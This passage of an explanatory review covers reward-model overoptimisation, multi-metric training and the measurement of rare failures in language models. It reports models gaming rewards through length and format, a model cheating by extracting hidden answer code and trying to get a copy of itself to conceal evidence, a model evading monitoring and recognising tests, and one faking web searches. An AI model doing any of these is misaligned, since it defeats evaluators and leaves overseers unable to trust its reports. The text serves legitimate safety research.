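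Dominance also doesn't account for rare failures that the metrics don't measure. Suppose version A beats version B on average helpfulness, refusals and factuality, but gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 queries, while B gives one in ten million. The difference would change the average refusal score by about a thousandth of a percentage point, so A would still dominate B and the developer would discard the safer version.

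If the rate of rare failures were independent of the three measured metrics, the front on all four would have, by the recursion, about 76 versions. The developer would keep only the 29 that are on the front for those three and discard the other 47. The version with the fewest rare failures would have a 2.9% chance of being kept. That chance would be higher if versions that score well on average also tended to have fewer rare failures, and lower if they tended to have more.

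### Adding a measure of the tail

One remedy is to make the tail a separate metric. The tail value at risk is the average score of a model's worst outputs, for example the worst 0.1%. If the developer includes it, the version with the best measured tail is always on the front. The rule for choosing a version from the front must still give the tail enough weight or set a minimum for it.

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) compares the whole distribution of scores instead of choosing one cut-off. Under second-order stochastic dominance, one model beats another if, for every p from 0 to 100, the average score of its worst p% of outputs is at least as high as the other model's. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would then choose that model. First-order dominance is stricter, requiring the score at every percentile to be at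 least as high.

The method combines several metrics by replacing each output's score with its percentile among the outputs of all the models, then taking a weighted geometric mean of the percentiles. In a test of 12 models with 5,000 instructions and eight metrics, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by win rate but close to last by both first-order and second-order dominance. Since the two kinds of dominance gave nearly the same result, the test is stronger evidence against win rates, which ignore the size of a loss, than for giving the tail special attention.

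In a second test, Nitsure and colleagues collected about 200,000 completions from each of five models and scored them on six measures of toxicity. The two kinds of dominance gave the same overall ranking. The test measured tails, but only within its samples, and a failure that occurs once in a million outputs would have only about an 18% chance of appearing in 200,000. Percentiles also don't measure severity, since a disastrous output can have almost the same percentile as one slightly worse than the rest.

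Strict dominance often fails to rank two models, so Nitsure and colleagues also use a relaxed version that allows some violations. A rare failure can have almost no effect on the relaxed ranking. Suppose model X scores 80 on 999 of every 1,000 outputs and 0 on the remaining one, while model Y always scores 79. On the worst 0.1% of outputs, Y averages 79 and X averages 0, but X has the higher overall average. The relaxed test measures violations by the squared gap between the two models' cumulative scores, summed over all percentiles. Only about 0.06% of that total counts against X. This is far below 8%, the strictest limit they used, so X would rank above Y.

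A separate metric for the worst 0.1% would show the difference between X and Y clearly, but it would reveal much less about rarer failures. A failure that happens once in a million outputs makes up only a thousandth of the worst 0.1%. If that failure scored 0 and the other bad outputs averaged 20, it would lower the metric by 0.02 points.

The tail metric is also noisy, so choosing the version that scores best on it favors versions that got lucky. With 10,000 answers per version, the worst 0.1% is ten answers. Suppose all 1,000 versions have equally bad tails and the scores of the worst answers have a standard deviation of 10. The average of ten has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the best of the 1,000 versions would look about ten points better than it is. Adding this noisy metric to three independent metrics would also enlarge the front from 29 versions to 76.

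The developer can reduce the problem by measuring the tail again with new answers from only the versions on the front. The first round used ten million answers. Dividing the same number among the 76 versions on the front gives each about 130,000, of which 130 are in the worst 0.1%. Choosing the best of the 76 on these new measurements would overstate its tail score by about two points instead of ten. A third set of answers, used only to check the winner, would give an unbiased estimate of how the judge scores that version's worst answers, though any error in the judge would remain.

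## Experiments that optimise models against several metrics

Training a system against metrics changes the system, whereas choosing among finished systems does not. Several groups of researchers have measured how quality changes as they optimise a model against one reward model, several versions of a reward model, or rewards for different qualities. Most of them report average quality, so their results show when optimisation starts to make typical answers worse, but not whether rare failures become more common, such as harmful answers going from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

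### One reward model and a gold standard

Finding the point where quality peaks takes a great many human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold standard. Their experiment had four steps:

1. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher.
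2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. These were the proxies.
3. The researchers optimised a language model against one proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. As optimisation went on, they tracked the average gold score of the answers.

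They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model. The standard formula for best-of-n follows from how the answers rank. Let q be the share of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is $nq^{n-1}$. Therefore

$$KL = \int_0^1 nq^{n-1}\,\ln\left(nq^{n-1}\right)dq = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

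For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. If the model can write the same answer twice, the formula is an upper bound.

With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, two curves fitted the gain in gold score over the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

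The table below uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, for best-of-n:

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0.00 |

Best-of-n overoptimises slowly here because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit above n = 1,000 was a prediction.

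Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL limit that works for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

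The gold standard is itself a model, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues regard this as the experiment's main limitation. They also warn that the results might not carry over to human judgement, because reward models tend to be correlated with each other.

The average gold score also hides rare failures. The researchers scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a harmful answer scored ten standard deviations below the average, and optimisation raised the frequency of such answers from one in a million to one in 10,000. The average would fall by only 0.001, too little to see on any of these curves.

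### When to stop optimising

The obvious remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. For best-of-n, the fitted curve peaks at the n for which d = α/(2β). But fitting the curve requires measuring the goal at several levels of selection, and using it beyond the measured range assumes that the errors keep growing in the same way.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. It raised the model's proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not its gold score. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

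Without measurements of the goal, a developer could set the limit by how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper bound on the gain that any method can achieve with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits the gain when there is little optimisation, and the second limits it when there is little data. Once K is well above ln(pM), more optimisation can't raise the bound and may only exploit the proxy's errors.

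Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, ten times as much data justifies roughly ten times as many candidates. But the returns are small. If p is 1 and K is large, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the bound from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with newer models than Gao and colleagues used. The gold-standard model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score at any n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. A linear function of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak score, or about 95% to 96% when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

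Those percentages make the evidence for this exact formula look stronger than it is. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of ln M fitted about as well as the square root, so the data are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically. The proof also assumes that the true qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. It allows for random noise in the labels, but if the labels are systematically wrong, more data only makes the reward model learn the wrong preference more accurately.

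According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) explains the turning point geometrically. A system's possible behaviours form a region with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that region. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face on which the proxy and the true reward conflict.

Suppose a model can split ten units of effort between x and y. The proxy is 2x + y and the goal is x + 2y.

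| Stage | x | y | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| The model reaches its limit of ten units | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Full optimisation | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

Until it reaches the limit, the model can raise x and y together, which improves both the proxy and the goal. After that, it can raise the proxy only by moving effort from y to x, which lowers the goal.

This picture leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is at most θ, any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction can't lower the goal. In the example θ is 37°, so steps within 53° are safe. The first part of the path follows the proxy's direction exactly, but the second is at 72° to it, so the developer should stop at the corner. The rule assumes that the developer knows a limit on the angle, and therefore that the error is not too large in any direction. There is no obvious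 way to find that limit for a large language model.

Developers can also keep the reward model up to date by collecting new human feedback during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the coefficients stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a total gain of

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

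The second round adds 0.69βd and the tenth adds only 0.11βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a study by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining similarly slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less. Retraining works on errors that new feedback can correct. If the people giving the feedback favour confident answers, as the reward model does, retraining will not correct that error.

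Another way to limit selection is soft best-of-n, for which Aouad and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Verdun and colleagues. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{score}}$, instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer. If λ is 1 and three answers score 0, 1 and 2, it picks the top one 67% of the time. But if a fourth answer scores 10 by mistake, it picks that one more than 99.9% of the time. Soft selection therefore reduces the effect of moderate errors but gives almost no protection against a very large one.

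### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to make the proxy harder to exploit by combining several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-standard experiment with open models, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters and a language model with 1.4 billion. They trained five proxies on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

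They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The third rule lowers the reward for answers on which the reward models disagree. Here is how the rules would treat three invented answers, with a multiple of one half:

| Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
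| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If one reward model overrates the first answer, that answer scores higher than the second under the mean, but not under the other two rules. If all five overrate the third answer, it scores highest under every rule. Coste and colleagues state that using the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the true reward.

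With best-of-n up to 12,500 candidates, all three rules did better than a typical single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher without label noise, and up to about 75% higher (70% in the paper's abstract) with 25% of the labels wrong, which is close to how often human raters disagree. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

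Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final model noticeably worse.

With noisy labels, training on the mean made the variance between the five reward models' scores about 2.5 times as large, which suggests that the model was finding answers that only some of the reward models overrated. With the variance penalty, one of the cautious rules, the variance grew by only about 20%. Four or five reward models were enough for most of the benefit.

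This experiment favours ensembles, though, because the gold model produced both the labels and the final scores. The labels could therefore be noisy, but not biased relative to the goal. Human labels can be biased, and every reward model trained on them may then learn the same bias.

### Faults that every reward model shared

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used three tasks. Two of them, chatbot answers and summaries of Reddit posts, relied on human preferences. The third rewarded news summaries that stayed consistent with the article. The researchers pretrained a language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose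 members shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

Before combining the scores, Eisenstein and colleagues had to make them comparable across reward models. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. If each model's scores are shifted by a different constant, the lowest or median score isn't meaningful. They therefore added a small penalty in training that pulls the scores for each pair of answers towards a sum of zero.

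The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit task, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models with separate pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

On the Reddit summaries, separate pretraining gave the best results with best-of-n:

| Reward used for selection | Chosen summary beats one from the original model |
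|---|---|
| A typical single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining removed about a third of the losses, and separate fine-tuning removed about a seventh. How the scores were combined mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall than the alternatives.

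In reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single reward models and rarest with separately pretrained ensembles. The main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. A second evaluator, a general language model not trained on that data, detected more overoptimisation. A held-out metric that shares its training data with the proxies can therefore miss some overoptimisation.

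Eisenstein and colleagues also found five faults that no ensemble prevented, because all the members rewarded them:

- About half of the chatbot's answers came to use a list format, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- The longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled, so the model was copying more.
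- Summaries of news articles became shorter when the reward was for factual consistency.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

The human preferences contained at most a weak version of these habits. People slightly preferred longer summaries, for example, and training turned this into a much stronger tendency to write long ones. The researchers suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree about borderline cases, but that training moves the model far from the data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Averaging cannot remove this shared error, and training steers the model towards it.

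### Holding each reward at a threshold

The members of an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing. A developer who wants helpfulness, refusals and factuality needs rewards for different qualities, and each may stop being useful at a different point. Early stopping then works badly, because optimising one reward further may make the model worse while optimising another would still improve it.

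Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied optimisation against several metrics using GPT-2 and two rewards for continuing a conversation. One reward measured how closely the words of the model's reply matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used the average of several other automatic metrics in place of human ratings.

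Training on either reward alone made the evaluation score rise and then fall. The reward level at which the score peaks is called the proxy point. When the two rewards were used together, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate proxy points. A developer therefore can't find the right thresholds by testing each metric in isolation.

Instead of adding up the rewards with fixed weights, Moskovitz and colleagues kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each average reward $M_i$ to reach its threshold $\theta_i$. Training maximises

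$$-KL + \sum_i \mu_i\,(M_i - \theta_i)$$

and adjusts the weights $\mu_i$ as it goes. If a reward is below its threshold, its weight rises. If it is above, its weight falls and can become negative, so the model loses reward for going further. In a variant where the weights couldn't go below zero, the intent score drifted past its threshold, and the final result was slightly worse.

Both versions beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had allowed ten runs to find good ones. The version with negative weights also held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low made the results worse, as did using the separate proxy points instead of the joint ones.

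The method needs access to something close to the goal to find the thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the training required by searching for thresholds during a single run, but they note that more than two rewards would be a harder test. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to one reward from a language model and uses the most conservative of several measured thresholds.

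Holding a reward at a threshold assumes that the reward's error is small up to that level and that the level marks the same quality throughout training. The constraint also restricts only the average reward. Suppose the threshold is 70 and one answer in 10,000 exploits a fault to score 1,000. Those answers raise the average by less than 0.1, so they would barely affect the constraint.

### Which reward the model exploits

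More recent experiments with several rewards suggest that training favours whichever reward the model can increase on almost any answer without solving the task. Training favoured brevity in Li and colleagues' experiments, and format and length in Yuan and colleagues' run with equal weights.

The study *Better Call Reward* trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using three weighted scores as rewards: citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and length (0.3). Each score was the number of standard deviations above the original model's average. Correct answers earned no extra reward. The table shows the results on 320 new questions.

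| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Gives an answer in the required format | 90% | 11% |
| Gives the correct answer | 50% | 7% |

All three rewards rose. Length had the lowest weight but changed most relative to the usual variation between answers. Its standard deviation was about 67 words, so the extra 86 words added only about 0.4 points to the total reward, which rose by more than one point. The length reward therefore did the most harm without contributing the most to the total.

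Longer replies were harmful because they left less room for the answer. The model could write at most 256 tokens and was told to put its answer last. In the second half of training, its replies averaged 250 tokens. The researchers can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of room, and they suggest testing it again with a higher limit. It answered roughly 35 questions and got 66% of them right, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%, so this is only weak evidence that it could still do the task. The study also used only one training run and one set of weights.

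Early stopping would have had to happen very soon after training began, because accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps to 33% after 45. The total reward was still rising, so only a separate measure of accuracy could have prompted the developer to stop.

Each component of the reward was also capped at three standard deviations, so the total could never exceed 6. Capping helps when the main danger is a few very large errors, because it rules out the extreme rewards in the theorems on heavy-tailed error. Here, though, the damage came from a modest gain on almost every answer. The cap on the length reward was also too high to help, since answers kept earning points for length up to about 308 words, far more than would fit in 256 tokens.

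Adding a conflicting reward may restrain a model less than developers hope. Nothing in the legal experiment discouraged long answers, but Li and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both rewarded correct answers, and accuracy still fell. When rewards are added up, a model can offset a loss on one with gains on the others. The same is true of a rubric that adds up points for separate items.

A reward for correctness matters only if it exceeds the points a model can earn without being correct. In the legal experiment, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the long replies late in training scored about 1.0. A correct short answer would need a bonus of more than about two points to outscore the long replies. The alternative is to reward brevity only in correct answers, as Li and colleagues do.

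Two metrics can also have opposite faults. Eisenstein and colleagues found that rewarding summary quality made summaries longer, while rewarding factual consistency made them shorter. Training on a suitably weighted combination of both might keep the length about right, though they didn't test this. It wouldn't prevent a fault that increases both rewards. Copying from the source could be one, since a copied sentence is usually consistent with the text it came from.

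These models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* finds overoptimisation across training methods and model sizes, including methods that train no separate reward model, so there is little reason to expect it to disappear in larger systems. But its form could change. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

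The legal experiment also included a score meant to detect this kind of failure. The score, which was not used in training, combined citations, legal terms and length to measure how lawyerly an answer looked. But the reward depended on the same three features, and the score depended mostly on length. After training, almost all answers, correct or not, scored close to the maximum of 1, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

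## Whether rare failures change after training against metrics

Counting failures before and after training isn't enough to show how rare failures have changed. Failures may become rarer everywhere, or the common ones may disappear while the worst remain. They may also shift to situations that the metrics don't test, or become rarer but more severe.

### Four results with the same failure count

Suppose that before training, 99.9% of queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the other 0.1%, the risky queries, each have a 1 in 100 chance. A million queries then produce about 110 harmful answers, 100 from ordinary queries and 10 from risky ones. If training then cuts the chance for ordinary queries to 1 in a million but doesn't change it for risky ones, the total falls to about 11, of which 10 come from risky queries.

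The model now gives a tenth as many harmful answers, but someone who sends a risky query 100 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

A test of 1,000 queries would probably miss all of this, because it has a 90% chance of showing no failures before training and a 99% chance afterwards. A test of 100,000 queries would show about 11 failures before training and one after, which is enough to detect the overall improvement. But only about 100 of those queries would be risky, and they would produce about one failure before training and one after, too few to show whether the failure rate on risky queries had changed.

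Other results fit the same total:

| Result | Harmful answers per million queries | What the total hides |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 110 | Risky queries fail 1% of the time |
| Rarer everywhere | 11 | Risky queries now fail 0.1% of the time |
| The worst remain | 11 | Risky queries still fail 1% of the time |
| Moved | 11 | 10 of the 11 are in a language that makes up 1% of queries and that no metric tests, where failures are nine times as common as before |
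| Rarer but more severe | 11 | Each failure does 20 times as much harm, so total harm doubles |

### Limits on average damage

A training objective that controls only an average can still allow a few very bad cases. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) gives a short proof for the case where a developer fine-tunes a safe model on a new task. The paper measures damage on each safety prompt by how far training lowers the log-probability of a known safe answer. Suppose the developer limits average damage to 0.01 and considers damage above 1 unacceptable. Just under 1% of prompts could still have damage slightly above 1 if the rest had none.

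Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the share of prompts with unacceptable damage instead. In their main experiments, at most 5% of 5,000 safety prompts may suffer damage above 0.1. Gradient-based training can't use a count like this directly, because the count jumps when a prompt crosses the limit. They therefore use a stricter condition that changes continuously. With $\Delta_i$ as the damage to prompt i, it is

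$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(1+\beta(\Delta_i - 0.1),\ 0\bigr) \le 0.05$$

Entesari and Fazlyab set β to 10, which reduces each term to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$. The condition then limits the average damage to 0.005, counting improvements as zero so that they no longer cancel damage to other prompts. Because the limit applies only to the average, a single prompt among the 5,000 could still have damage of 25, making its safe answer about 70 billion times less likely. An exponential penalty, which they also describe, would restrict a single extreme case much more tightly.

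### The same failure before and after fine-tuning

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measured how fine-tuning changes one narrow kind of failure. They trained Qwen3-8B to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens. The model fails when it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the tokens.

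A sample of 2,000 answers from each model typically contained no failures, either before or after fine-tuning. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand answers in total to confirm that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

Published tests of larger models are often too small to show whether training changed the rate of rare failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a 2025 study of training against scheming, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which found no misgrading in 2,800 runs of a trained version of o4-mini. With no failures in that many runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.11%, ten times the rate before training in the example above. They also cite a rate of 0.0% for one kind of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because that figure is rounded, the rate could be as high as 500 cases in a million.

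Their own method, ALE, reduces the number of answers that need a label by making the failure more common. It compares the probability of each possible next token, u, under the models before and after fine-tuning, then exaggerates the difference in the opposite direction:

$$\ln p_\alpha(u) = \ln p_{\text{before}}(u) + \alpha\,\bigl[\ln p_{\text{before}}(u) - \ln p_{\text{after}}(u)\bigr] - \text{constant}$$

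Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values move the model past the original in the direction opposite to fine-tuning. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The researchers used the token probabilities of those failures to calculate s, the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate against α. They then extrapolated along a straight line with that slope to α = 0 and α = −1. On this line, fine-tuning divides the failure rate by $e^s$, so a slope of 1.5 would cut it by a factor of about 4.5.

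Across 41 tests on short pieces of code, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. But ALE gives no extrapolated estimate if the slope is zero or negative, so a developer can't use the line to show that training made a failure more common.

The direct counts on five programming tasks also give some evidence about which failures remain. In the table, overlap is the share of a checkpoint's failures whose program also appeared among the exaggerated model's failures. Both checkpoints come from the same fine-tuning run.

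| Security weakness | Failure rate, earlier checkpoint | Failure rate, later checkpoint | Overlap, earlier | Overlap, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable encryption inputs | 0.39% | 0.012% | 90% | 0% |
| Unsafe loading of data | 0.43% | 0.008–0.010% | 96% | 0–12% |
| Poorly checked signatures | 1.4% | 0.11% | 82% | 61% |
| Weak encryption | 0.72% | 0.009% | 100% | 94% |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 2.9% | 0.019% | 99% | 97% |

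The ranges in the second row cover two later checkpoints. Failures became rarer in every task, by factors of 13 to about 150. In the first two tasks, though, most of the remaining failures took forms that the exaggerated model hadn't produced. Since that model reverses the changes made by training, training probably did little to suppress these forms.

This is the pattern in which common failures disappear and others remain, but the evidence is limited. The later checkpoints in those two tasks had only 21, 8 and 5 failures, and a small variation on an old mistake may count as a different program. The study also doesn't report how severe the failures were.

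### When the remaining failures are milder

A yes-or-no safety metric doesn't distinguish a slightly careless answer from complete instructions for a weapon. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training models to either comply or refuse makes this worse, because a model trained this way may give a full answer if it misjudges the user's intent. They describe two requests for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 refused the more openly suspicious one but answered the other in detail.

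Their alternative multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. Some invented answers to a dangerous request show the effect:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Safe general advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Advice with one slightly risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The product removes any reward for a severe violation, but it can still favour a mild one.

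Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Unsafe answers from the model with the new training tended to be less harmful than those from the old one. The new model gave unsafe answers slightly more often on malicious requests, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly mild.

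The difference between two released models was larger. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a judge model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Those models also differ in design, data and general ability, so we can't attribute the gap to safety training alone.

The percentage of unsafe answers that are severe can fall even when the number of severe answers stays the same. If a model gives 40 severe and 60 mild unsafe answers, and training adds 100 mild ones, the severe share falls from 40% to 20%. Human ratings of all answers avoid this problem. In a controlled comparison on 2,000 prompts, reviewers found that the new training cut the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third.

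This experiment is fairly good evidence that the form of a safety metric affects how bad the remaining failures are. But the new training also used different example answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The controlled comparison was between two trained models and included no measurement from before safety training. It also used about 36,000 answers from each model, which is too few to study failures as rare as one in a million.

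### Fewer visible failures in newer models

Developers rarely publish matched training runs for their largest models. Comparisons between successive releases are more common, but they are harder to interpret because the model and the reliability of the tests can change at the same time.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a clear case of a score that depended on how the testers handled failures. It measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

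| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If the model had hidden its cheating better, the first method would have given it a higher score with no gain in ability. METR tested only a finished model, so its result doesn't show that training on metrics caused the cheating. METR also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat.

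METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying if it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to.

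If Sol and Astra misbehaved equally often, but a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags. OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that detection fell in this way, but they do make the count of flags weaker evidence of improvement. The simulation would also have only about a 5% chance of showing a failure that occurred once in a million tasks.

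The same uncertainty can arise when a model recognises that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo Research as saying that, because Astra so often recognised its tests, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". The results therefore can't settle whether Astra behaves worse outside tests.

Held-out tests help answer the narrower question of whether safety training works only against the attacks used in training. OpenAI's fixed tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of these prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any training data. OpenAI also used held-out attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted a defence as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models against these adaptive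 attackers.

By contrast, OpenAI tested resistance to malicious instructions in outside content with an automated attacker from the same programme it used for training. The rate of successful resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. That is a large improvement, but the test gives less information about unfamiliar attacks.

Astra's pre-training data and the grading in its reinforcement learning also changed, so comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol can't show which metric, or which part of training, caused the improvements.

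### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well OpenAI could predict failure rates in use. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. Judge models then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers applied the same judges to its real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

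The researchers finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real failure rates, although the forecasts included a correction to the method made after the release. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, predicted and actual failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation also predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the usual tests.

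However, the simulation did little better than a forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the previous model's rate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in eight of 11 such cases.

Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

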